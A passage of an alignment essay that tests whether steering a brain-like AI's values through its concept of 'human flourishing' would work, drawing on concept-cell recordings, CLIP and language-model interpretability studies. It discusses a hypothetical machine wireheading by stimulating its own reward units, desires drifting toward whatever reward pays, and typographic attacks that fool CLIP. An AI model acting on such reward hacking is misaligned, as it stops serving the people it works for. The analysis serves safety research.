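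Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, warns against confusing the properties of a representation with the properties of what it represents. A map may show a lake as a blue patch a centimetre wide. A walker who uses the patch to choose a route to the lake doesn't want more blue ink. Adding ink would make the lake look bigger on the map but wouldn't improve her walk.

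The third premise contains the confusion Hurley describes. The machine evaluates a plan with its units, as the walker does with the patch. To want those units to be active, the machine would have to value a thought *about* its units, which is different from a thought about people's lives. Byrnes makes a similar distinction about human thinking in *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*. While doing algebra homework, a person might think "now solve for x" or "here I am, at the desk, solving for x". The second thought is about oneself and has its own valence.

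Two machines with identical concepts could therefore behave very differently. Let $o_p$ be the outcome that a machine predicts from plan $p$, let $V$ be the valence it currently assigns to thoughts, and let $a_p$ be how active it predicts its flourishing units will be after the plan. Suppose that building a clinic scores 6 on both $V(o_p)$ and $a_p$, while running a current through the machine's own flourishing units scores 0 on $V(o_p)$ and 100 on $a_p$. A machine that picks the plan with the highest $V(o_p)$ would build the clinic, while one that picks the plan with the highest $a_p$ would run the current through its own units.

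Byrnes has the first kind in mind. He says the machine wouldn't alter itself to believe falsely that people were flourishing, because a plan to alter oneself is also a thought, and the machine would judge it by its present values. He makes a similar point about cocaine, which he has never taken. He knows it would give him very intense feelings, but the thought of taking it leaves him mostly indifferent.

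The wire's score of 0 may be too low. The thought "I'll make my flourishing units fire" includes flourishing, so in Byrnes's weighted-average model it would take on some of flourishing's value. Suppose flourishing has a valence of 10 and everything else has 0. If flourishing makes up 40 percent of the thought about the wire, that thought scores 4. The clinic may take years of permits and construction, and if flourishing makes up only 30 percent of the thought of building it, that thought scores 3.

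The machine would then choose the wire even though the designers had found the right concept. To avoid this, it has to count the thought of people going without a clinic against the plan. That takes the same response to loss that turns the moon-lover against the supervillain, and Byrnes is still unsure of the details of that response. The distinction between vehicle and content shows that a machine *can* value something outside itself, but not that a machine with this way of scoring thoughts would do so reliably.

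### When the designers reward activation

The distinction gives no protection if the designers reward activation regardless of its cause. In a variant Byrnes has sketched, they reward the machine in proportion to how strongly each thought activates its flourishing assessor. A vivid daydream about a happy village could then bring as much reward as helping a real one, with far less effort. If the machine had such a daydream by chance, the reward would raise the valence of daydreaming through ordinary learning, and the machine would do it more often.

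This can happen even if the machine doesn't want reward or know about it. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes how continued learning brings an agent's desires closer and closer to whatever the reward function rewards, including things the programmers never intended to reward. So a machine that at first chooses the clinic could gradually come to choose the wire. His 2023 plan reduces this danger by stopping or limiting updates to valence, but that would also make an initial mistake last.

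Philosophers have not settled whether humans and other animals are more like the first machine or the second. In *On Valence*, Carruthers compares two theories of the good or bad feeling in emotions and desires. In one, the feeling is a command directed at an experience, such as "more of this!" In the other, which he favors, the feeling represents something as having value. The command theory is closer to the third premise, because a moon-lover's pleasure would be a command for more experiences of the moon. If Carruthers is right, that premise describes animals poorly. How a machine works would depend on its designers' code and on what it had learned.

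### Finding the vehicle first

The worry about the wrong content remains, because the methods for finding a concept through its name all produce a vehicle, such as a set of units or a direction in activation space, without establishing what it represents. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* gives the example of a vision model that appears to recognise dogs. Even after finding the part of the network that does this, one can still ask whether that part represents dogs or just fluffy-looking things.

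Readers can easily miss the gap between a vehicle and its content because, as the same introduction points out, researchers use "feature" for both. Olah and colleagues, in their 2020 work on image-recognition networks, wrote that features are connected by weights, which can only be true of something inside the network. They also wrote of "dog related features, including heads", which belong to dogs. A team that announces it has found "the flourishing feature" may have located a vehicle without establishing its content.

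Some philosophers doubt that there is always a settled fact about what the activity stands for. Egan argues in a 2025 book that the vehicles that carry content are real parts of the brain, but that the content researchers assign to them depends partly on what the researchers are trying to explain. Mace and Roskies discuss the book in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* and think these two claims are in tension.

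If Egan's view also applied to machines, the question of what the units really represent might have no answer apart from the purposes of the people asking it. The designers could still investigate whether the units respond to a contented family that nobody is talking about, and whether the machine makes plans to help such families. These facts matter for safety under either view of content.

### The paper moon

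In his answer about self-deception, Byrnes says that if he thought the moon was wonderful, he wouldn't alter his mind to believe that "the moon" was a white paper circle taped to his ceiling. He would reject the plan because, by the values he has when he considers it, the paper isn't the moon.

The commenter who brought up bodybuilders replied that people fail at this all the time and that "you can't value what you can't perceive." Someone who can perceive the moon only as a white disc in the sky will protect a white disc, and the paper would satisfy them. The commenter also gave the example of people who value "peace and harmony" in their social group and often end up avoiding every argument, which makes the conflicts harder to resolve.

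Such people may also have a reason to resist correction. If you tell the owner of the paper moon that it isn't the moon, you are asking them to give up something they can easily protect and worry about a distant rock that they can't. They judge your suggestion by their present values, which count the paper as a moon, so they think accepting it would leave them worse off. The commenter accepted Byrnes's point that judging plans by present values helps prevent self-deception, but noted that it also helps preserve a mistake someone has already made.

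Byrnes answered that he can care about creatures outside his light cone, so far away that no signal could pass between him and them. He developed the example in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, where an all-powerful being called Omega offers him a button that harms aliens he will never meet. On the first day, pressing it would put an annoying speck of dust in one alien's eye and save 100,000 people from HIV, so he would press it. By the tenth day, pressing it would vaporise a planet of billions of happy aliens and get his spouse a small bubble tea. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever know.

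Byrnes suggests that this could work much like imprinting in his sketch of the gosling. Crude innate detectors for faces and voices train a predictor when people are present, and the predictor keeps responding to thoughts of people after they leave. The aliens may have no faces and speak in gurgles, but the idea of them suffering is similar enough to those thoughts to trigger the predictor. This is a hypothesis combined with Byrnes's report of his own reactions, so it is fairly weak evidence about the brain, but it is enough to show that caring about something doesn't obviously require perceiving it.

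The commenter then said that what matters instead is whether you can *represent* the thing. If you think the moon is a piece of paper, then when you say you care about the moon, you care about paper. If you want people to be happy but can't tell a genuine smile from a pained one, in practice you can only care about an upward curve of the lips.

This is a better argument than the one about perception, but it still goes a little too far. People can have separate ideas of two things they can't tell apart by sight. Most people can't tell a good forged banknote from a real one by looking, but they want the real one and might pay for a test. If someone really does think the moon is paper, what their word "moon" refers to depends on which theory of reference is right, and philosophers disagree about that.

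The commenter is right about cases where the thought is missing altogether, and Byrnes's example of distant aliens doesn't help there. A machine that learned about people from videos might have one unit that responds equally to contented families and to families acting contented for the camera. The designers could give that unit any valence they liked, but the machine wouldn't prefer real contentment to acted contentment because its world model wouldn't represent the difference.

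Byrnes has a similar worry about his social-instincts plan. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he considers a machine that cares so much about the "welfare" of teddy bears that it spends resources on them that could have gone to people. Such a machine might know that teddy bears are stuffed toys, as many people who are fond of them do. So the world model has to represent a difference, and whatever assigns the valence also has to respond to it.

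## Whether a name and its object share a representation

Byrnes's search starts from a name, but the designers want the units that represent what it names. So the plan works only if the phrase "human flourishing" activates some of the same units that are active when the machine sees or imagines people flourishing. If names and things used entirely separate units, the designers would find only the units for the name.

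Researchers have looked in human brains and artificial networks for representations shared by a name and its object. They have mostly studied things much simpler than flourishing, such as film stars, dogs and bridges.

### Concept cells

Doctors place electrodes in the brains of some people with severe epilepsy to find where the seizures start before operating. The electrodes can also record single neurons, often in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala.

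In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported that some neurons in the human medial temporal lobe respond to one particular person. Rey, Ison and colleagues (2014), in *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe*, describe one that fired for seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and for none of 80 other pictures. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes another that responded to Halle Berry even when she was masked as Catwoman. It also cites a 2009 follow-up in which a neuron in the hippocampus fired for three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name, and a neuron in the nearby entorhinal cortex did the same for Saddam Hussein. Neuroscientists call neurons like these concept cells.

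Those early studies presented each picture or name only about six times, too few to tell whether a cell responds to the name the same way it responds to the face. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, presented each one 30 times to six patients. For every person, they used three pictures, the written name and the name spoken by a synthetic voice.

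Of the 450 recorded neurons, 35 responded to at least one person. Seven of these responded to more than one, giving 47 neuron-person pairs. In 77 percent of the pairs, the neuron tended to respond to different pictures of the person. It responded to the written name in 38 percent, the spoken name in 45 percent, and all three in only 28 percent. One neuron that responded to all three fired about 4 times a second at rest and about 14 times a second for anything to do with Jackie Chan.

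Even when a neuron responded to both a picture and a name, the two responses often differed. The table gives the share of such pairs with a statistically significant difference.

| Pair of stimuli for the same person | Different strength | Different timing |
|---|---|---|
| Two pictures | 20% | 8% |
| A picture and the written name | 35% | 44% |
| A picture and the spoken name | 37% | 55% |

The timing differences aren't very surprising, since a spoken name takes time to hear. The differences in strength matter more, because someone could sometimes tell from the neuron's firing alone whether the patient had encountered a face or a name. Rey and colleagues think names and pictures probably reach these neurons from different parts of the cortex.

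A larger study found a similar proportion of neurons that respond to names. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, recorded 1,415 signals in 17 patients, nearly half of which came from small groups of neurons that the electrodes couldn't separate. Of the 314 that responded to exactly one picture, 86 (27 percent) also responded to the matching written name. The share was 43 percent in the amygdala and 32 percent in the hippocampus, but only 12 percent in the parahippocampal cortex.

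The patients then learned a short story made from their pictures and retold it from memory. In the hippocampus and amygdala, concept cells fired more in the five seconds before the item they respond to appeared, when neither its picture nor its name was in view. This is encouraging for Byrnes's plan, which attaches valence to thoughts regardless of what the machine is seeing. But the patients were retelling the story aloud, so some of the firing may have come from thinking of the name.

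### The limits of sampling

Niediek and colleagues showed each patient 100 to 150 pictures, chose up to twelve that set off a neuron, and then tested the names that went with them. A neuron that responded to a name but not to any picture wouldn't be among the 314. The study therefore measures how often a neuron for a face also responds to the name, but Byrnes needs to know how much of everything that responds to the name also responds to the thing. That share could be much lower than 27 percent.

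Most neurons in these experiments didn't respond to anything presented, but many might have responded to something else. Rey and colleagues cite an estimate that about 0.2 percent of neurons in the region fire for any given familiar concept. A neuroscientist who can record only a few hundred neurons therefore can't choose a concept and expect to find neurons that fire for it. A machine's designers wouldn't have this limit, because they could record every unit.

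The concepts were also favourable cases, because they were people, places and objects that the patients already knew, and all were far less abstract than flourishing. Nearly all the evidence comes from pictures and names, not from the things themselves. One patient had a neuron for "Professor Elger", presumably the paper's co-author C. E. Elger, but even he appeared in the experiment as a photograph and a written name.

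Concept cells are also less selective than their nicknames imply. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* notes that the Aniston neuron responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, but not to Aniston standing next to Brad Pitt. The Winfrey neuron responded weakly to Whoopi Goldberg. In *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* (2024), a neuron that responded to the smell, picture and written name of liquorice also responded to the smell of anise, a common ingredient of liquorice sweets. Perhaps the Aniston neuron stood for the show, or for something that has no short name, but the experimenters could only name it after one of the pictures they showed.

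These neurons probably also hold only part of what a person has in mind. Neurons in the visual cortex respond in a more graded way and keep more detail of what the person saw, and Rey and colleagues argue that a full memory combines both kinds of response. If a brain-like machine worked similarly, a name and its object could share only a small core of the machine's activity, with much of what makes a particular life go well stored elsewhere.

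### Words and barks

Psychologists have approached the question with behavioural experiments that test what a word brings to mind that other cues don't. In a task that Gary Lupyan and Sharon Thompson-Schill used in 2012, people heard either the word "dog" or a dog barking, then decided whether a picture matched. They did better after the words. *Words affect visual perception by activating object shape representations* (2018) points out that the sounds were just as familiar and unambiguous.

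Pierce Edmiston and Lupyan offered an explanation in 2015. A bark always comes from a particular dog, and one can usually hear whether it is large or small, and perhaps whether it is angry. The word "dog" doesn't specify any of this. A bark therefore brings to mind a specific dog, which may not look much like the one in the picture, while the word brings to mind the category. *Linguistic labels cue biological motion perception and misperception* (2021) describes a more general version of this idea, the label feedback hypothesis, which holds that a word emphasises the features that best distinguish members of a category from everything else.

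In a related experiment, Lupyan and Spivey (2010), in *Making the Invisible Visible*, flashed a letter very briefly on some trials and nothing on others, and asked people whether a letter had been there. People were better at telling the two apart after hearing the letter's name, but not after seeing a preview of the letter. The name helped only when it matched the letter. The benefit was larger for people with more vivid mental imagery, which fits the idea that the name evokes something like an image of the letter.

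*Spoken words affect visual object recognition* (2025) used brain recordings and found that words in a person's first and second languages both affected visual processing differently from natural sounds. This suggests that words and sounds don't simply deliver the same information at different speeds.

This mostly suits Byrnes's purposes, because he wants the general concept and a name seems to be a better route to it than an example. But a word may evoke the typical case and leave out the particulars. If a machine worked the same way, "human flourishing" might evoke whatever best distinguishes flourishing from its absence in the training material, such as healthy children, shared meals and graduation days. A hermit who is happy alone, or a nurse who loves the night shift, might activate those units only weakly. Byrnes's suggestion to label examples as well as the phrase should help, as long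 as the examples include some unusual lives.

The experiments measure how well people recognise pictures, which is indirect evidence of what a word evokes. They also work best for things with a typical look and sound. Flourishing has neither, so it isn't clear what a typical case would be or whether two people would agree on one.

### CLIP and the labelled apple

Artificial networks avoid the sampling problem, and one of the first clear results came from CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021. CLIP has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. OpenAI trained them on pictures and captions from the internet so that a picture's list would be close to its caption's list. To classify a photograph, a user gives CLIP several possible captions and picks the one whose list is closest to the photograph's.

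Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined units on the image side and found some that resemble concept cells. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him, spiders, and an image of the word "spider". The researchers judged that 38 of 50 sampled units in one layer had a clear interpretation. They were wary of the name "concept neurons" because it might encourage people to read too much into the units. The units also respond, more weakly, to loosely associated things, so the researchers preferred to think of them as topic features. That would put them in a different row of the table of candidates from the one Byrnes wants.

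The researchers then tested what happened when a word and an object didn't match by putting misleading handwritten labels on household objects. In the best-known example, CLIP classified a Granny Smith apple correctly until they attached a paper label with "iPod" written on it, and then classified it as an iPod with near certainty (Rohin Shah, Alignment Newsletter, 2021).

The researchers printed a word eight times across each of 1,000 photographs, covering 7 to 8 percent of the pixels, to test how often it would change the classification. The word "trash" changed the classification to a waste container for 95 percent of the photographs, and "shark" changed it to a great white shark for 62 percent. Even "meow", which doesn't name an object, changed it to a Siamese cat for 46 percent.

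Shah also describes the opposite experiment, in which Stanislav Fort added the correct word to every picture in a standard set of test images. CLIP's accuracy rose from 87 percent to 100 percent, so for its classifications, an object's written name is better evidence than the object's appearance.

A shared representation can therefore let the word override the object. This is worrying for a plan that uses a concept's name to find its representation, because a machine whose concept of flourishing worked this way would respond more strongly to the word "flourishing" on a poster than to a street of contented people.

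### Whether the apple disappears

Shah cautions against concluding that CLIP "thinks" the apple is an iPod. The task forced the model to choose one category, and it may have represented an apple with a piece of paper on it.

Made-up numbers show how this could happen. Suppose CLIP's score for "apple" is 6 and its score for "iPod" is 0 before anybody adds the label. The label raises the second score to 9 and leaves the first unchanged. Networks usually turn scores into probabilities by this rule:

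$P(\text{iPod}) = \frac{e^{9}}{e^{9} + e^{6}} \approx 0.95$

The network now assigns 95 percent to "iPod", although it represents the apple as strongly as before. Shah later reported that better-worded captions greatly reduce these errors, which supports his interpretation.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, found more direct support by changing the network. They studied attention heads, components that move information between parts of an image, in the last fifth of the layers of five CLIP models. Some of these heads responded mostly to written text and others to objects. When the researchers stopped the text-reading heads from passing on information from the picture, average accuracy at naming the object in four sets of images with misleading words rose from 46–58 percent to 70–82 percent. Accuracy on ordinary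 photographs fell by only one point.

So the information about the object was usually still there, and the word reached the final representation by a partly separate route. Designers could similarly block the route for speech in their machine and check whether the units they had found still respond to people flourishing. Any that stopped responding would be poor candidates. The rest would not need the words, but they might still respond to them as strongly as to people flourishing once the route was open again.

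Shah's reading is less reassuring about the designers' plan than about CLIP. A valence is a single number for a whole thought, much as CLIP's answer is a single category for a whole picture. If the designers take that number from the units that the word and the thing share, the machine might recognize that it is considering a poster and still score the poster highly.

Other models have the same weakness. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) reports that misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26 percent on average. Part of the reason, according to *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026), is that several of these models use CLIP's image network to process images.

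A brain-like AGI may be less easily misled by written labels than CLIP. CLIP learned to match pictures to captions, and the text in a picture is often an excellent clue to the caption. A system that learns by predicting what happens next gets much less help from a false label. It would expect an apple to be crunchy and to turn brown after a week in a drawer, whatever its label. Misleading words affect people too, who are slower and less accurate at naming the colour of the word "green" when it is printed in red. But people can slow down and get it right, whereas Goh and colleagues found that CLIP made a great many errors.

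### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

A language model's concepts can extend beyond words, even though the model learns mostly from text. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known example in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic offered to the public at the time.

The method differs from subtracting a baseline because nobody has to choose a word first. The researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary:

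$x \approx b + f_1(x)\, d_1 + f_2(x)\, d_2 + \dots + f_n(x)\, d_n$

Here $x$ is the list of activations for one token, $b$ is a constant, each $d$ is a direction, and each $f$ is how active that direction is. The largest dictionary had about 34 million entries, or features, and fewer than 300 were active on a typical token. The researchers then looked at the text that activated each feature.

One feature responded most strongly to text about the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers tested it on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek, it was the most active feature on average in every one. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, even though the dictionary had learned from text alone. This range of languages goes well beyond what the image side of CLIP could handle in 2021. CLIP had a unit that responded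 to "thank you" in English, French, German and Spanish, but Goh and colleagues found no case where CLIP's image side responded to the meaning of a word in a non-Latin script.

The feature responds to the bridge's Korean and Greek names, which share almost no spelling with the English one, so it can't stand for a sequence of letters. It could still stand for any mention of the bridge in any language. Anthropic's summary for general readers calls it a feature "sensitive to mentions" of the bridge, and a later Anthropic announcement also mentions pictures, in parentheses. Whether the feature stands for mentions of the bridge or for the bridge itself hardly matters to people studying a chatbot, but Byrnes's question depends on it.

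The feature also activates on text that isn't about the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues had another model rate about 1,000 pieces of text that activated it. Nearly all the strong activations fitted the description, but weak ones often came from other San Francisco landmarks or other bridges. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time the feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the Golden Gate Bridge, and that naming features after their strongest examples gives "a false sense of security". Templeton and colleagues think that very weak activations don't mean much and that the strong ones matter most for what the model does.

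They are probably right about a chatbot. Faint activations would matter more in a machine that chose among plans by adding up activations. If a loosely related idea scored 0.1 and the valued concept itself scored 10, a hundred loosely related ideas would count as much as one real success. The designers could reduce this problem by treating every activation below some threshold as zero, which Templeton and colleagues say can make features more specific without much loss.

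The researchers also set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. So the feature influences what the model writes and doesn't merely accompany certain inputs. But this doesn't show whether the feature represents the bridge or talk about the bridge, because a chatbot can only answer in text and either kind of feature would make it write about the bridge.

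### Drawing what a word evokes

Wybitul and colleagues, whose concept vectors came up earlier, published a method in January 2026 that produces a picture of what a word evokes. Like Byrnes, they start from the word. They wanted to find the layer at which a model's representation of a word begins to match its representation of what the named thing looks like. Earlier studies had found a match only from the middle layers onwards.

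They used Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers that accepts both text and images. For a word such as "octopus", they computed the concept vector at one layer. They then took a plain grey square and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to make the model's representation of the picture point in the same direction:

$I^* = \arg\max_I \; \text{sim}\big(r_\ell(I),\, r_\ell(w)\big)$

Here $r_\ell(w)$ is the vector for the word at layer $\ell$, $r_\ell(I)$ is the vector for the picture, and "sim" is cosine similarity. An optimiser can easily satisfy a formula like this with meaningless speckle that exploits a quirk of the model. To discourage that, the researchers built each picture from both coarse and fine components, and repeatedly shifted it and added noise over 600 steps.

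They showed the finished picture to GPT-5, which had no part in making it, and asked, for example, which animal it contained. If GPT-5 recognised an octopus, the vector for the word "octopus" must have held some information about what an octopus looks like.

The test covered more than 100 words at seven layers. At the first layer, GPT-5 recognised about 70 percent of the seasons, more than half of the animals, half of the activities and 30 percent of the celebrations. Emotions, probably the closest category to flourishing, reached 30 to 60 percent in the early layers, although there were only five. The language model had learned only to predict text that came with images, and nobody had trained it to match words with pictures at any layer.

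The result depends heavily on the hint. When the researchers asked what was in the picture without naming a category, only animals scored reliably well, at about 45 percent in the early layers. They suspect that the pictures are too blurry for an unguided guess. Even with the hint, there are dozens of possible animals or activities, so chance can't explain those scores.

Almost no pictures of famous people were recognisable at any layer, even those of Einstein and Marilyn Monroe. This is odd, since concept cells are easiest to find for famous people. The failures may be due more to the method than to the model, because although a recognisable picture shows that a match exists, a failed one may only mean that the optimiser didn't find it.

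Recognition also fell to nearly zero for most categories at layers 15 and 20. In roughly these layers, the vectors for "apple" and "orange" were closer to those for white noise than to those for photographs of either fruit. A second model, InternVL 3 8B, had no such gap, so this may be peculiar to Gemma. Comparing the word with the best-matching patch of each photograph, instead of an average of all patches, also removed most of the gap.

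The gap is still a concern because the layer where a vector best makes a model mention a thing might be one where the vector is hard to connect with the thing's appearance. Macar and colleagues chose a layer about 60 percent of the way through a larger Gemma model, and the same depth in the small model falls inside the gap, though the two models needn't match layer for layer.

Many of the strangest pictures contained written text describing the object instead of showing the object itself. Nobody had asked for text, but the optimiser could produce any picture that matched the vector. The researchers didn't count how often text appeared, but it was often the reason GPT-5 recognised an object or a city without a hint. If designers used this method to check a vector for "human flourishing", they might get a picture of people living good lives or a picture of the words "human flourishing".

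### Reaching a concept and belonging to it

Together, these studies make it fairly likely that a name would activate some of what the thing itself activates, at least when the thing is familiar and concrete and the system has learned both. They show that the word activates a representation it shares with the thing, but not that this representation excludes the word.

A unit that responds both to photographs of Jennifer Aniston and to her name might stand for the woman herself, with the name as one way of bringing her to mind. It might instead stand for either the woman or her name, or for everything connected with her, including her co-stars. Any of these would explain the responses, and would still do so if the unit also responded to drawings, translations and a recording of her voice.

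Designers who search by name rely on the phrase "human flourishing" to make the machine represent flourishing, just as a friend's footsteps on the stairs make you think of your friend rather than of the footsteps. A response to the phrase is therefore not a fault in itself. The problem arises if the machine treats the phrase as an instance of human flourishing.

Cases where the word and the thing disagree are much better evidence. Somebody who picks up an apple labelled "iPod" may think of an iPod for a moment but still knows it is an apple, whereas CLIP classified it as an iPod. None of the recordings from patients included a conflict of this kind, such as Aniston's name printed under a stranger's face, so they don't show whether a concept cell would follow the word or the picture.

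The equivalent for flourishing would be a hungry crowd waiting under a banner with the phrase on it. A machine with the right concept could read the banner, briefly represent people living well, and still give its representation of the crowd a low score. If removing the banner lowered the score a lot, the designers would know that the words were contributing to it directly.

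## Telling talk of a thing from instances of it

The hungry crowd under the banner is one of many cases in which either a thing or talk about it is present without the other. Designers could use such cases to test the units they have found. Each row of the table describes one test, and the columns give the expected response from a unit for each candidate described earlier. The last column covers both the general concept and its instances, because a unit for either should respond to people flourishing.

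| Test | The word form | Someone saying it | The topic | A belief or attitude | Flourishing itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A street party that nobody remarks on | Off | Off | Off | Off | On |
| A dictionary entry for the phrase | On | Off | On | Off | Faint or brief |
| A visitor saying "There is no human flourishing in this prison" | On | On | On | On | Faint or brief |
| A teacher quoting the phrase as an example of a noun phrase | On | On | Off | Off | Faint or brief |
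| Greek villagers discussing, in Greek, how well their neighbours are doing | Off | Off | On | On | On |
| Switching the units on and watching what the machine predicts | The sound or spelling of the phrase | A person about to speak | Talk about good lives | Somebody hoping or worrying | People in good health and good company |

The street party is the most useful test, because only flourishing itself should activate the units. A unit that detects cheerful gatherings would also pass, so the designers might add a party whose guests were ordered to attend and smile.

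Some entries read "faint or brief" because nobody can understand a denial without thinking of what it denies. The mistake would be to then expect the prisoners to be contented.

Nobody has run these tests for flourishing on a brain-like AGI. The evidence comes from language models, which learn about the world mostly from text. For them, the closest equivalent of a silent street party is a passage that describes something without naming it.

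### Injecting a word's vector

Researchers have often tried the last test in the table on language models. Lindsey told a model that a researcher could inject "thoughts", and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While the model answered, he added the vectors he had extracted with "Tell me about {word}" to its activations. He counted an answer as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported a thought before using the concept's name. The report had to come first because a model that had already written the name could have inferred the injection from its own output.

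At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model he tested, succeeded about 20 percent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect anything.

The replies fit several columns of the table. When Lindsey injected the vector for "dust", the model mentioned dryness and fine granular matter, and for "constellations" it mentioned Orion and the Big Dipper, as if it were thinking of the things themselves. For "amphitheaters", it wrote that the *word* had appeared in its mind. When Lindsey made the dust injection too strong, the model wrote "There's a faint, almost insignificant speck of dust", as if some dust were present.

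These details are weak evidence. Lindsey warns that the model may invent everything in its reply beyond the detection and the name. A model inclined to talk about dust would probably mention dryness whatever the vector stood for.

Another of his experiments suggests that the vectors are closely tied to saying a word. He showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced its reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the reply an accident. It more often claimed to have meant the reply if he had added the bread vector to its activations on the earlier sentence, so the vector worked rather like an intention to say "bread". Lindsey thinks this is plausible because he took his vectors from a model that was about to talk about the word.

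He also asked models to write an unrelated sentence after telling them that something, such as aquariums, exists or that it doesn't. In Opus 4.1, the aquarium vector's activity differed little or not at all between the two claims. It differed more between instructions to think about aquariums and instructions not to. A representation of the topic should respond similarly to both claims, because a denial has the same topic as an assertion. But Lindsey measured the activity while the model was writing the unrelated sentence, so a difference might have shown up earlier, when the model read the claim.

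Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts in two of the largest open models and studied the mistakes. Qwen3-235B detected an injected thought in 3.6 to 53.9 percent of trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in only 1.3 to 13.9 percent. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple". The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words unrelated to the injected concept, whereas a model that could partly read an injected thought about violins might guess "cello".

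Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. When a model does name the right concept, they think the vector has made it more likely to mention that concept, as the vector would in any conversation. If they are right, a correct answer shows what the vector makes a model say but not what the vector represents.

Even the detections need careful interpretation. Neither model reported a thought in the trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But at one setting where Qwen often detected real injections, it also answered yes 16.3 percent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

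Results for one concept poorly predict results for another. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues report that Gemma3-27B detected injected concepts in 38.2 percent of trials on average, but the rate for individual concepts ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The model did well with garlic and scorpions but never detected irony, karma or pillows. Opus 4.1, by contrast, did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "peace".

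A model can also have a high success rate on one concept because it often gives that answer whatever was injected. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model named "programming" in 99.7 percent of the trials where researchers had injected that concept. It also gave that answer so often for other concepts that its average rate of guessing "programming" was 43 percent. Anyone testing a vector for "human flourishing" would need to know how often the model mentions flourishing after other injections.

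### Seen or only thought of

Researchers can ask a model that accepts pictures whether it sees the injected thing in front of it. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) showed six such models a plain grey picture and added a word's vector while the models wrote their answers. They asked the models to name the main object they saw, say whether anyone had injected a thought, and name the thought.

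Only Gemma-3-27B clearly did more than automatically output the injected concept's name. In 34.7 percent of trials, it correctly reported the concept as a thought rather than as something in the picture. When the researchers asked only for the main object and the first word that came to mind, the same injection made it name the concept in 3.3 percent of trials. It reported an injection in 3 of the 972 trials without one.

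In 22.7 percent of trials, however, the model reported the concept as an object in the blank picture. This never happened when the researchers halved the injection strength, and it happened in 51 percent of trials when they doubled it. So a vector made from a word can produce a report of either a thought or a visible object, depending partly on its strength. This is a reason to worry that, under Byrnes's plan, a very vivid thought of flourishing might count as flourishing.

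The reports of visible objects may be less serious than they sound. The researchers also injected objects while models described real photographs, and up to 87 percent of the captions mentioned an object that wasn't in the picture. But the models' answers to yes-or-no questions changed much less. If a model represented the photograph as containing a pizza, I would expect a direct question to reveal this about as often as a caption does. The injection may partly work by making the model more likely to write the word "pizza."

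With another wording of the prompt, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93 percent of ordinary pictures of objects, although nobody had injected anything. The false alarm rate with the original wording was 0.3 percent. Gemma's answers were associations with what it saw, such as "temptation" for an apple and "loyalty" for a dog. A designer who relied on the lower figure would have greatly overestimated how well the model separates what it sees from what comes to mind.

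### What word counts can do

Injection tests what a vector does. One can also test which texts activate the vector, without changing the model. Gangloff (2026) did this for mathematics, where one can say exactly what counts as an instance, in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*.

He had a language model write up to 90 texts about each of 201 mathematical concepts and told it not to name the concept, though 38 percent of the texts did. He then made concept vectors from the texts in the usual way, by subtracting a baseline. For comparison, he built a second set of vectors using only which words and pairs of neighbouring words each text contains, with more weight on rarer ones.

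The scores are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen text about the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen text about something else, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The concept vectors reached 0.72 to 0.79, while word statistics, which require no understanding of mathematics, reached 0.98. A vector can therefore pick out the right texts while representing only their vocabulary.

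Gangloff then asked whether the vectors could be used to tell an instance from a near miss. In an abelian group, the order in which you combine two things doesn't matter. The whole numbers under addition are an example, since 2 + 3 equals 3 + 2. The ways of rearranging three objects, called $S_3$, form a group that isn't abelian, because swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives a different result from making those swaps in the opposite order.

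The vector for "abelian group" scored texts about $S_3$ significantly higher than texts about the whole numbers, as a topic vector would. A text about $S_3$ is quite likely to discuss whether order matters, while a text about whole numbers need not mention it. Across all the structures tested, the concept vectors' AUC for recognising instances was between 0.44 and 0.67, no better than word statistics.

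The model represented this information quite well, though the usual recipe for concept vectors had missed it. Gangloff trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, on statements of the form "x is a c". On structures that weren't in its training data, the probe separated true statements from near misses with an AUC of about 0.85 in a small model and 0.98 in a larger one.

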